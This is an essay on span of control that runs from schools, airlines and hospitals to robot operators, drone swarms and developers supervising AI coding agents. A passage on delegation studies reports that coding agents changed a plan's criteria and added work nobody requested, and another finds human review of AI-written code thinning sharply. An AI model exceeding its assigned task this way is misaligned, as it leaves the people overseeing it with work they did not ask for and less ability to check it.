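They then compared spans with average scores on standardized tests, allowing for class size, spending on teaching, teachers' pay and experience, and students' ethnicity and poverty. Scores were 0.11 points higher for each extra teacher per school administrator, and 0.31 points higher for each extra school administrator per central-office administrator. Districts far from the span expected for their circumstances also did better than those close to it, contrary to Woodward's claim about typical spans.

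These gains are small. Districts typically differed from the average by 3.3 teachers per administrator, which corresponds to a difference of less than 0.4 points, while the model's predictions were typically off by about seven points. Having one fewer student per class was associated with a gain of 0.93 points, about the same as having eight or nine more teachers per administrator.

The gains are also less certain than they look. The analysis treats every district-year as a separate observation, although a district usually changes little from one year to the next. Meier and Bohte adjusted for the year, but this removes only the effects shared by all districts in that year. The two estimates are 2.4 and 2.8 times their standard errors, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about two. If four years of data on a district contained no more information than one, these ratios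 would fall to 1.2 and 1.4.

In another respect, the estimates may be too low. A district that employs fewer administrators can hire more teachers and reduce class sizes, which is one of the main reasons to widen spans. The model leaves out this benefit because it holds class size constant.

Bohte and Meier (2001), in *Structure and the Performance of Public Organizations*, used the same districts to study when span matters most. They expected span to matter little for very easy tasks, which almost any organization can manage, and for very hard ones, which few can. As they expected, span affected student performance most on moderately difficult tasks, so an average over all tasks could hide a larger effect on some of them.

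### Different goals, different answers

The best span may also depend on an organization's goals. Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty found in 2005 that the best span for one goal of American school districts was not the best for others, according to Cheon's *Moving Luther Gulick to Asia* (2022). A district therefore has to decide how much each goal matters before it can choose a span.

Cheon studied 101 Korean public agencies from 2006 to 2009 and compared their spans with two measures of performance, customer satisfaction and a government grade converted to a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra department head reporting to the chief executive was associated with a grade 0.055 points higher, and each extra 100 employees per department head with a grade 0.12 points lower. Neither span had a clear relationship with customer satisfaction.

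The two results for grades could be the same effect, although Cheon interprets them as opposite effects at different levels. If an agency reorganizes its 1,200 employees from six departments of 200 into eight of 150, the chief executive's span widens while the department heads' spans narrow. Any benefit from having more department heads would appear as a benefit of wide spans at the top and narrow ones below.

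The lower-level figures also can't be true spans of control. Agencies averaged about 190 employees per department head, and one had more than 1,200, so there must have been other supervisors in between. The result is better evidence about department size than about how many people one person can supervise.

According to Cheon's summary of their 2000 article, Meier and Bohte also found that wide spans helped at the top and hurt in the middle. In their 2003 analysis of the Texas districts, wide spans helped at both levels. With effects this small, even the direction may depend on how researchers define a level and which other factors they control for.

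Cheon found no curved relationship between span and performance in the Korean data and suggests that managers stop widening spans before they reach the best span. That would explain why grades kept rising with the chief executive's span, but not why they fell as the number of employees per department head rose.

### Airline departures

The jobs involved in preparing an aircraft for departure depend on one another, so a delay in loading freight also holds up the people at the gate. In a study of departures published in 2001, which she revisits in *Engaging co-workers in relational leadership*, Gittell found that having more supervisors per worker went with better coordination, and through it with better quality, faster turnaround and higher productivity. She had expected airlines whose staff coordinated well to need fewer supervisors.

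American Airlines averaged 33.8 frontline airport workers per supervisor, while Southwest Airlines averaged 8.7. American's supervisors had little time for anyone except "the bad apples". When a flight was late, headquarters required them to assign the delay to the group that seemed responsible. Such a system gives workers more reason to defend their own group than to explain what went wrong.

Southwest's supervisors tried to find out why a delay had happened and how to prevent the next one. One station manager explained, "If we're screaming, we won't know why it was late." The supervisors also loaded bags and filled in at the gates. Working alongside the staff taught them enough about the job to give useful advice, and it earned them respect.

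This coaching takes time. In a 40-hour week, a supervisor with 33.8 workers has 71 minutes for each. A supervisor with 8.7 workers has 138 minutes for each, even after spending half the week on frontline work. That work takes less than half the week away from supervision, because the supervisor does it alongside the workers. A manager's own work therefore reduces the feasible span most when it takes them away from the team.

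American's span was also less extreme than the ratio suggests, because the company appointed frontline workers as lead agents to do part of the supervisor's work. They helped direct operations but had no responsibility for coaching, feedback or discipline, the part that Gittell thinks mattered most.

She cites research showing that when work is more interdependent, supervisors do not spend significantly more time coordinating it, and workers do more of the coordinating themselves. This supports Suojanen's point that a group can settle much of its own business. It does not necessarily mean that such groups need less supervision, since staff may coordinate well because their supervisor has spent time building shared goals and explaining how each job affects the others. A baggage handler, for example, can see whether a bag is on board but may not know why the flight left late.

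Gittell gives a plausible account of how coaching could improve departures, but Southwest and American differed in more than their spans. A Southwest supervisor described the company as family-oriented, and when someone there took a three-hour lunch, colleagues dealt with it before a supervisor had to. Narrow spans may work less well in a company where supervisors use the extra time to look for people to blame.

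The gains from extra supervisors also have to cover their wages. Southwest's ratio works out to 11.5 supervisors per 100 workers, and American's to about three. If supervisors and workers earned the same, Southwest's workers would need to be about 8% more productive to cover the difference, or less if one counts the bags that supervisors load.

### Hospital wards

Hospital studies cover much wider spans. *Nurse Manager Span of Control in Hospital Settings* (Boned-Galán, López-Ibort and Gascón-Catalán, 2023) reviews 21 studies, none of which assigned spans at random. Only three dealt with patients. Where nurse managers had wider spans, medication errors and hospital-acquired infections were more common and patients were less satisfied. The reviewers suggest that overloaded managers spend their time on urgent staffing problems and have little left for checking how nurses carry out procedures.

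The type of ward could also explain some of this. An intensive care unit needs many nurses, and its patients are especially vulnerable to infection. Its manager would have a wide span and its infection rate would be high even if the span had no effect. Researchers have to compare similar wards, or adjust for how ill the patients are, before they can attribute infections to the span.

The results for staff are mixed. Several studies found lower satisfaction under wide spans, but one found no difference. Doran found a relationship between span and staff turnover, but other studies found none. One study linked wide spans to greater flexibility and professional development, perhaps because nurses with a busy manager take on more responsibility.

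Cathcart and colleagues (2004) provide some of the more useful evidence because they studied hospital staff before and after a change in span. Employees under managers with wide spans were less committed to the organization, and their commitment improved after it narrowed the spans by adding managers. Because the comparison is over time, lasting differences between units can't explain the improvement. But employees may also have responded to being listened to by management, and that effect might fade.

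A wide span could also make good leadership less effective. Doran's *Impact of the Manager's Span of Control on Leadership and Performance* examined which leadership style works best under different spans. *Effects of Leadership and Span of Control on Nurses' Job Satisfaction*, by McCutcheon, Doran and colleagues (2009), studied the question in seven Canadian hospitals. Managers who inspired their staff or rewarded good work had more satisfied nurses and patients. The wider the span, the smaller these benefits were, and the more harm managers did by staying uninvolved or stepping in only when something went wrong.

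One study concluded that no leadership style could overcome the effects of a very wide span. This is a strong claim for a study of 41 managers. The study also surveyed 717 nurses and 680 patients, but nurses with the same manager share the same span, so the number of managers limits what the data can show about span.

Jacobsen and colleagues studied a larger sample, 393 nursing managers and 1,699 nurses in Danish hospitals. Nurses reported more active leadership and higher job satisfaction under medium spans than under narrow or wide ones. This is the clearest support here for a curved relationship. Still, the study measured what nurses thought of their managers and jobs, not how well they cared for patients. The sample also averaged only about four nurses per manager, so one unhappy nurse could noticeably lower a manager's rating.

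A count of direct reports may miss much of a nurse manager's load. Meyer, O'Brien-Pallas and colleagues (2014) found that teamwork did not vary with span, but was worse where managers had more areas to run or more staff who were not their direct reports. *Front-line managers as boundary spanners* (2011) suggests that the time managers spend in contact with staff may explain the support they give better than span does. For example, a manager with 60 nurses on one ward may spend more time with them than a manager with 40 nurses across three wards.

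A wide span doesn't weaken every kind of leadership either. In *Span of control and ethical leadership in highly professionalized public organizations*, Jensen, Hansen and colleagues surveyed Danish hospital doctors and did not find that they learned less from a manager's ethical example when the manager had more people to lead, as the researchers had expected. Doctors may learn professional standards mainly from their training and colleagues, which would leave less for the manager to teach.

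### Team size and engagement

The most recent large dataset comes from Gallup, which measures engagement, meaning employees' involvement in and enthusiasm for their work. Harter reports an analysis of 92,252 teams in 104 organizations. Among teams of up to 19 people, more engaged teams were more productive and had lower turnover. Among teams of 20 or more, this relationship depended on the industry.

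Gallup compared the performance of more and less engaged teams within each size group, so its results do not show that smaller teams perform better. Large teams could have a weak link between engagement and productivity and still produce more per person than small ones.

Gallup also combined seven surveys with 44,025 responses. Among employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were engaged, whatever the size of their team. Among the rest, one in four were engaged. Harter concludes that open communication matters more than the number of direct reports.

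But team size may affect how many people get feedback. Suppose 60% of employees get it in teams of six and 20% in teams of 25. At Gallup's rates, 52% would be engaged in the small teams and 34% in the large ones, even though feedback works equally well in both. Comparing only people who get the same feedback hides this disadvantage of a wide span. The gap between 70% and 25% may also exaggerate the benefit of feedback, since people who already like their jobs probably rate the same conversation more highly.

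Harter reports that managers who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work are less engaged than other managers, and that the gap widens as their teams grow. Team size makes little difference to on-site managers but more to remote and hybrid ones. Managers whom Gallup rates as highly talented stay engaged even with 25 or more direct reports and heavy workloads of their own. Gallup sells tools for selecting managers and measuring engagement, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that talent matters more than span.

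Lichtenberg also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 75% of human-resources leaders thought managers were overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. This is the leaders' opinion about managers' whole job, and wider spans are only one possible cause of the overload.

### Why wide spans look good in schools and bad in hospitals

Outside the laboratory, none of these researchers could assign spans at random. Firms tend to form larger teams when the manager can cope with them and the staff need little help. If a bank gives its best managers fifteen people and its weakest ones six, the large teams may perform better, even if each would do better still with fewer people. Similarly, a school district that hires extra administrators because its students are doing badly can end up with both narrow spans and poor results, even if the narrow spans didn't cause the poor results.

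In hospitals, the bias can go the other way. A hospital short of money may cut both managers and nurses, which widens spans and leaves fewer nurses for each patient. If patients did worse because of the nursing shortage, a researcher who looked only at managers would blame the wider spans. These two biases could make wide spans look good in schools and bad in hospitals even if span had no effect in either.

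Typical spans also differ between schools and hospitals. The average Texas administrator had about 14 teachers, while the Health Management Academy cites averages of 50 to well over 100 staff for nurse managers. If performance peaks at a medium span, schools may be near the peak and hospitals far beyond it, so a straight line fitted to data from one setting can't predict performance in the other.

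Studies that follow the same teams as their spans change would avoid some of these problems, but Bro, Langagergaard and Jacobsen noted in *Span of control and leadership satisfaction in public and private organizations* that such studies were lacking. Their results would still need careful interpretation, because firms seldom change spans alone. A company that removes a layer of management often cuts staff and introduces new software at the same time.

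### What holds across settings

The evidence fits the view that a wide span does harm when it takes away contact the work requires, and it does not support a universal best span. Teachers do much of their work alone in a classroom, and Texas school districts with wider spans did slightly better. Airport staff, who depend on each other minute by minute, did better with supervisors who had time to coach them. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing both kinds of work in one study, so it remains a reasonable guess.

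Small changes in span probably matter less than how the manager spends their time. Adding two people to a team of eight may have no detectable effect, while ending the manager's weekly conversations with the whole team could do more damage without changing the span. Very large changes are riskier. Going from 9 subordinates to 34 cuts the time available for each by almost three quarters, so a firm would need to show which parts of the supervisor's work have become unnecessary or who will do them instead.

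A company with forty similar branches could test this by widening the spans in twenty of them, chosen at random, without changing staffing or software. After a year, it could compare the two groups' errors, resignations and waiting times for decisions. It should also record how often managers talk to each employee, since that would help explain any difference.

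## One operator, many robots: measuring the span over machines

Most research on schools, airlines and hospitals compares spans with results but doesn't measure how much of the supervisor's time each subordinate takes. Robotics researchers measure this directly, by timing how long a robot works acceptably on its own and how long its operator then needs to correct it. They use these two times to calculate how many robots one operator can run.

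### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep working at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, defined the two times it depends on. Neglect time is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to bring it back to peak performance. For identical robots that work independently,

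fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot works acceptably for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes the operator can attend to three other robots, so the fan-out, including the first robot, is 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4.

This is a time budget like the ones for human subordinates. Each robot takes up 4 minutes in every 16, a quarter of the operator's time, so four robots use all of it. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. A planning robot therefore took up about 43% of the operator's time and a non-planning robot about 60%, so an operator could run two planning robots but only one of the others.

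Fan-out also depends on the standard of work. If the operator in the first example accepts worse performance, the neglect time might rise from 12 minutes to 20, and the fan-out from four to six. But a robot that has gone further wrong may take longer to put right. If the interaction time rose to five minutes, the fan-out would be only five. A span is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the quality of work the supervisor expects, which Lockheed's scoring table does not specify.

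Crandall and colleagues measured these two times with 40 students who guided simulated robots through mazes. The students repeatedly had to leave a robot for a set period to do arithmetic or guide a second robot. The researchers recorded how the first robot's performance fell in the meantime and how quickly it recovered.

After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that had a list of points to visit were still working at about 40% of capacity. Robots that waited for an instruction at each junction had almost stopped making progress. Robots that students drove with a joystick needed nearly constant attention, so their fan-out was close to one.

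A smaller test with a real robot in a condemned building was less conclusive. The robot could not locate itself precisely, so it sometimes misplaced the points on its list. It performed better when the operator gave it instructions at each junction, as long as the operator kept returning to it. Neglect times measured in a simulator may therefore be wrong for the same control method in a real building.

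### When robots differ or share work

One operator may be unable to manage a mixed team of robots even when the total load is low. Crandall and colleagues' test is whether the operator can leave each robot alone long enough to attend to all the others. Suppose one robot needs a minute of attention after every two minutes alone, and another needs four minutes after every 36. Together they take up about 43% of the operator's time. But whenever the operator spends four minutes on the second robot, the first goes two minutes too long without attention. The operator would have to split the longer job into shorter pieces. A manager faces the same problem when one subordinate has urgent questions and another needs long meetings.

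The researchers also tested whether measurements on single robots predict how a team performs. They took the measurements from 13 people, then asked 24 others to guide three robots around a maze and collect nine goals. The predicted completion times were mostly close to the actual ones, but in complex mazes with the simpler controls, the teams finished much faster than predicted.

The operators reduced their workload by stationing the robots in different areas, waiting for goals to appear nearby and ignoring robots in quiet areas. This worked because any robot could collect any goal. The formula did not account for this because it assumes that no robot can do another's job. It also leaves out the opposite case, in which robots depend on each other and the operator has to coordinate them.

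### Waiting for the operator

Fan-out is an upper bound on how many robots one operator can direct. To reach the fan-out of four in the first example, each robot must need help exactly when the operator finishes with the one before, and the operator can never rest. In practice, sometimes two robots need help at once and one has to wait, and at other times none needs help.

The table uses the queueing formula from the earlier fire example. On average, each robot works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, but both times vary at random.

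| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Robots working unattended (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | none | 0.8 |
| 2 | 47% | 1.0 minute | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.4 minutes | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.2 minutes | 2.4 |
| 5 | 89% | 6.5 minutes | 2.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 9.3 minutes | 2.8 |

If four robots needed attention on a perfect timetable, three would keep working while the operator dealt with the fourth. When their requests are irregular, only 2.4 are working on average, and a sixth robot adds almost nothing. Olsen and Wood found a similar levelling off in a simulated search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots diminished after about eight, a number Olsen and Wood thought depended heavily on the task.

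Operators also perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time, according to several studies cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008). One of these studies is *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007). In the table, the 70% limit lies between three and four robots.

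Robots can wait a long time for help even when the operator's average load is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) recorded how much help one robot needed while it learned to handle various objects, and estimated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time. In the easiest task, the robot needed 21 seconds of help for 2,472 seconds of work, so the formula would allow 118 robots. But the paper warns that its averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times", and it did not test ten robots together.

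Cummings and Mitchell correct fan-out by adding waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Two minutes of waiting reduce the fan-out in the first example to 12 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 3. A machine waits either because the operator is dealing with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The operator also needs time to recall the situation after switching between machines. Cummings and Mitchell include this time in interaction time because they could not measure it separately.

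The correction is rough because a machine queues only while the operator is busy with another one, so adding the queue to interaction time counts some of the operator's minutes twice. Waiting also grows with the number of machines, so a figure measured with four may be wrong for eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction.

### Problems that nobody notices

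Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operators had to change plans when something unexpected happened. In most versions, they also had to order each aircraft to arm and fire. After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

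Operators took an average of 82 seconds to send a solution after selecting an aircraft in trouble. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Some operators forgot to attack a target and left the aircraft circling, and others let an aircraft fly into a danger zone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, counting the time operators spent on solutions as waiting.

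The operators used four kinds of display. The simplest was a table of times, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

In the harder session, allowing for waiting lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. The display with suggestions worked surprisingly badly because operators spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they missed problems elsewhere. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the effect of unnoticed problems is large enough to take seriously.

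Automation may make problems harder to notice. Cummings and Mitchell point out that operators with little to do can become bored or complacent. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that systems that adapt and delegate work leave operators with less understanding of what is happening and less time to intervene. A longer neglect time therefore widens the span by less than the first formula implies if the operator also takes longer to notice that it has ended.

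### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The most ambitious trials took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a U.S. Army base. They were part of OFFSET, a programme of the military research agency DARPA. The roboticist Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier theories and experiments had suggested one person could manage only a limited number of robots, because each additional ground robot increased the workload.

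*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. A commander in a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground vehicles to search buildings and find marked targets. The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, were above the threshold for overload. These occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest period of continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

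During that stretch, the radio network kept failing while the commander tried to get 30 simulated vehicles to respond. The number of robots had little to do with the difficulty. Another hard period was the 35 minutes when officials were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible. In that period, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5% during the rest of the shift. Commanders usually let vehicles sort out traffic jams themselves, but this one stepped in early to keep the vehicles moving.

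The figure of 100 needs qualification. In that shift the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though they were not necessarily all active at once. Only 91 real ones were available, so at least 12 were simulated. The commander directs simulated vehicles in the same way as real ones, but simulated ones never block each other, so they cause fewer exceptions. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and sometimes told the commander what to do next.

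The workload estimates are also uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, though one commander considered visual work the largest part of the job. Stress probably made the estimates of physical workload too high. The study also did not compare mission performance with 50 and 100 vehicles, so it shows that one trained person could manage a swarm of about this size but not that this size was best.

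### Commands to groups

The commanders could manage this many vehicles because they rarely directed them one at a time. They gave orders such as "survey this building", and a program called the dispatcher chose nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. The vehicles then planned their own routes and avoided obstacles. When the officials were watching, the opening plan sent out dozens of vehicles with eight orders.

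*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains the advantage of commanding several robots at once in terms of interaction time. If robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. A single command to several robots spreads the interaction time among them, so a one-minute order to ten robots takes six seconds per robot.

The help that individual robots need limits this gain. Suppose robots work alone for 12 minutes, an order takes one minute, and each robot needs an average of 12 seconds of individual help per cycle. Without groups, the operator spends 1.2 minutes per robot, which gives a fan-out of 12 ÷ 1.2 + 1 = 11. With groups of ten, the time falls to 0.3 minutes and the fan-out rises to 41. The fan-out cannot exceed 12 ÷ 0.2 + 1 = 61, however large the groups, because each robot still needs 0.2 minutes of individual help. Farach's model of managers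 has a similar ceiling, set by the decisions that AI cannot take over.

The commanders' experience fits this explanation. Both said that choosing vehicles by hand increased their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". Precise positioning was also difficult, for example when a ground vehicle had to stop within a small area to disable a target. One commander felt overloaded when the dispatcher could not be trusted and every order required picking vehicles individually. In one such shift, choosing a real drone instead of a simulated one could have endangered the people working nearby.

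A commander who issues eight orders to groups is in some ways closer to a manager with eight subordinates than to one with a hundred. The dispatcher chooses which vehicles carry out each order, which is part of the work that strike team leaders do at a fire. Unlike a human layer, it adds no salaries and little delay, but if it fails, the commander must take over all of this work at once, and the number of vehicles matters again. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but team size alone does not show how much work a human supervisor would have.

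In the last shift, two commanders divided the town between them. The one whose workload the researchers measured never reached overload and thought the job had become easier. The other thought it had become harder, because the two had to tell each other what they were doing near the boundary. A second supervisor can therefore reduce one kind of load but add the work of coordinating.

### A rule of one pilot per drone

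American aviation regulators were much more cautious. Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, took effect in 2016 and barred anyone from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver. This sets the span at one, however long the drone can fly without help.

One argument for such a limit is safety, since a drone in trouble may be above people and even a short wait for the pilot could be dangerous. But the limit makes large delivery services expensive. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams as saying that delivery drones make business sense at scale but will need one person to be responsible for many of them.

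The military trials do not settle whether that would be safe over a city. They took place on a closed site with safety spotters, and on one windy day drones fell from the sky. A regulator could instead ask a company to show how often its drones need help, how long they wait for it and what they do in the meantime. It could then allow one operator to direct more drones if they can land safely by themselves than if they need a pilot within seconds.

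### What managers could measure

Robot researchers have a way to calculate span from observed times, which most management writing on the subject lacks. A manager could use the same method by recording four times for each problem: when it began, when anyone noticed it, when the manager started on it, and when it was solved. Suppose an insurance clerk starts using the wrong form at 10:00. The manager notices at 10:40, is free to help at 10:50 and has explained the right form by 11:00. The problem went unnoticed for 40 minutes, then spent ten minutes in the queue and ten in interaction with the manager.

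The manager can also use these times to decide what to change. A second manager might have removed the ten minutes in the queue, but an automatic check on the form could have removed most of the 40. Training subordinates, or giving them orders that state their purpose, would lengthen the neglect time. Someone who knows only that the manager has twelve subordinates cannot tell which change would help most.

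The method needs care when applied to human teams. Crandall and colleagues warn that their measurements apply only to operators with similar skills, so one manager's times may not apply to another. Subordinates can ask for help before their work suffers, which shortens the time to notice a problem, but they can also be confidently wrong. They also learn from each other, so their neglect times are not independent.

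Fan-out also counts only the time spent correcting work. By that measure, an airline supervisor who coaches a baggage handler on a quiet afternoon is wasting time. If the coaching works, neglect time will lengthen weeks later, so a manager who records only a few busy days will miss the benefit.

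## How many AI agents people direct now

Starting another AI agent is easier than sending up another drone, and claims about how many one person can direct range from three to thousands. Much of this range comes from counting different things:

- agents that a person attends to, by instructing them, answering their questions and looking at their results;
- agents running under an orchestrator, meaning an AI agent or a program that divides work among other agents and collects their results;
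- agents whose output a person answers for, because that person approves it or takes the blame if it is wrong.

Suppose a programmer has three agents open. Two work alone, and the third is an orchestrator with 20 others under it. The programmer is responsible for all 23 agents but attends to only three. Three is the number comparable to a span of control, which counts only direct reports.

### Three sessions at a time

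Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people delegate to agents the most. In June, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding agents at once (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). Each agent worked in its own session, a separate window with its own conversation.

Eight of the 14 people typically ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight. One person also described giving 20 small, isolated issues to cloud agents, each of which presumably needed little attention.

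The developers mostly opened a second session to fill the time while they waited for the first. One developer who ran five or six at once was nearly always answering questions or redirecting an agent. The fan-out formula from robotics implies that someone who can manage at most three sessions gives each about a third of their attention.

The number of separate tasks available may also limit how many agents one person can direct. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not change each other's files. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

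All 14 people found coordinating and monitoring the sessions a burden. Some forgot what they had told an agent, and others discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Operators of simulated aircraft also failed to notice problems.

### Planning and monitoring support

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to reduce this burden. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests how to divide them among agents. A log summarizes each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer.

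In August the researchers tested ParallelPilot on 16 people from the same company. Each participant worked on two small software projects for 20 minutes each. Each project had six tickets, which are written requests for one change. Participants used ParallelPilot for one project and only the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for the other, and the researchers varied the order.

| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
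|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would feel comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

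Tickets per minute rose by 63%, while the peak number of agents rose by only 41%, so some of the gain probably came from dividing the work better or leaving agents idle for less time.

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The dashboard showed people when an agent needed attention, but they still had to work out what was wrong with the agent's code. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. Some also felt less familiar with the work once the tool kept track of it for them, which one described as "giving up my internal representation".

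The experiment left out code review, which could greatly reduce the headline gain of 63%. Participants averaged about 3.7 minutes per ticket without the tool and 2.2 with it. If they had also spent three minutes checking each ticket, and could do nothing else during that time, the gain would fall to about 27%. With ten minutes of checking, it would be about 12%.

Twenty minutes is also too short to show how well people recover their place the next morning. All the participants came from one company, and 15 of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. The tool's developers ran the test and showed participants a video about its method, so the training may explain part of the improvement. Of the eight people who started with ParallelPilot, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it. This carryover would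 make the tool's measured benefit too small, but it suggests that people can learn some of the method without the software.

### The work that delegation leaves

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers do for each agent session, which a count of sessions doesn't show. The researchers observed 19 experienced developers, who each worked on a task from their own project with their usual agents for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agents. The researchers derived seven stages from these observation sessions and used them to analyse 102 Reddit discussions containing 12,912 comments.

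The last column shows how many passages about each stage the researchers marked in the first 30 discussions.

| Stage | What the developer does | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | sets the goal, limits and criteria for success | 204 |
| Monitor | watches the agent work | 73 |
| Wait | leaves it running and does something else | 74 |
| Review | compares the finished work with what was wanted | 366 |
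| Teach | tells the agent what to correct | 127 |
| Manual fix | corrects the work personally | 40 |
| Update assets | records lessons in files or automatic checks for next time | 230 |

A third of the passages concern review and 7% concern monitoring. The passages show what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers also chose discussions with many such passages. Still, the difference suggests that watching agents work is a small part of supervising them.

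Waiting is the stage that allows a wider span, because the developer can attend to another agent while one works. One participant used the wait to plan and assign the next task, while another sometimes watched YouTube. Even when an agent works alone for an hour, its supervisor may not have time for more agents, because the finished work may need a long review.

Park and colleagues found that developers faced three demands at several stages. They had to keep agents to the original plan, because the agents changed its criteria or added work nobody had requested. They had to check the quality of code that already worked, since it could be repetitive or hard to maintain. They also had to keep understanding a program they were no longer writing themselves, so some still wrote the most difficult parts by hand.

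Developers reduced the load in three ways. They planned in more detail, for instance by listing the files an agent could change and the test that would show it had finished. They turned instructions they kept repeating into permanent files or automatic checks. They also had agents supervise other agents, most often by reviewing their code. One developer used models from several companies as reviewers because each missed different problems.

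Delegating supervision lets a developer run more agents without necessarily attending to more of them. But somebody has to set up the reviewing agents, decide when they should stop and deal with whatever they pass on. The study did not measure how much time this saved or whether the resulting code was better. It also introduced participants to an older model of supervising machines before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the stages they chose.

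### Twice the output, thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review when a whole software company delegated its coding to AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for inclusion in the shared code.

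The average developer at the company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate, which allows for changes affecting everyone at the company, is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

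The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level because it also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The table shows how reviewing changed. Its last column converts the shares into numbers, based on 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025.

| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Number per 100 earlier pull requests |
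|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% | 89 → 211 |
| A person wrote comments | 39% | 21% | 39 → 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 → 99 |
| Software reviewed it | 19% | 84% | 19 → 260 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount of code that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Careful reviewing per person hardly increased, although the study can't show whether reviewers were unable to do more or had decided it was unnecessary.

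Lighter review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the software caught enough of the mistakes, or people's approvals without comment had never improved quality much. But these measures miss defects that surface later and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its gain in output is probably larger than most firms can expect.

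The study did not count how many agents each developer ran, so it does not directly measure span of control. It does show that people can multiply the output they are responsible for without inspecting proportionally more.

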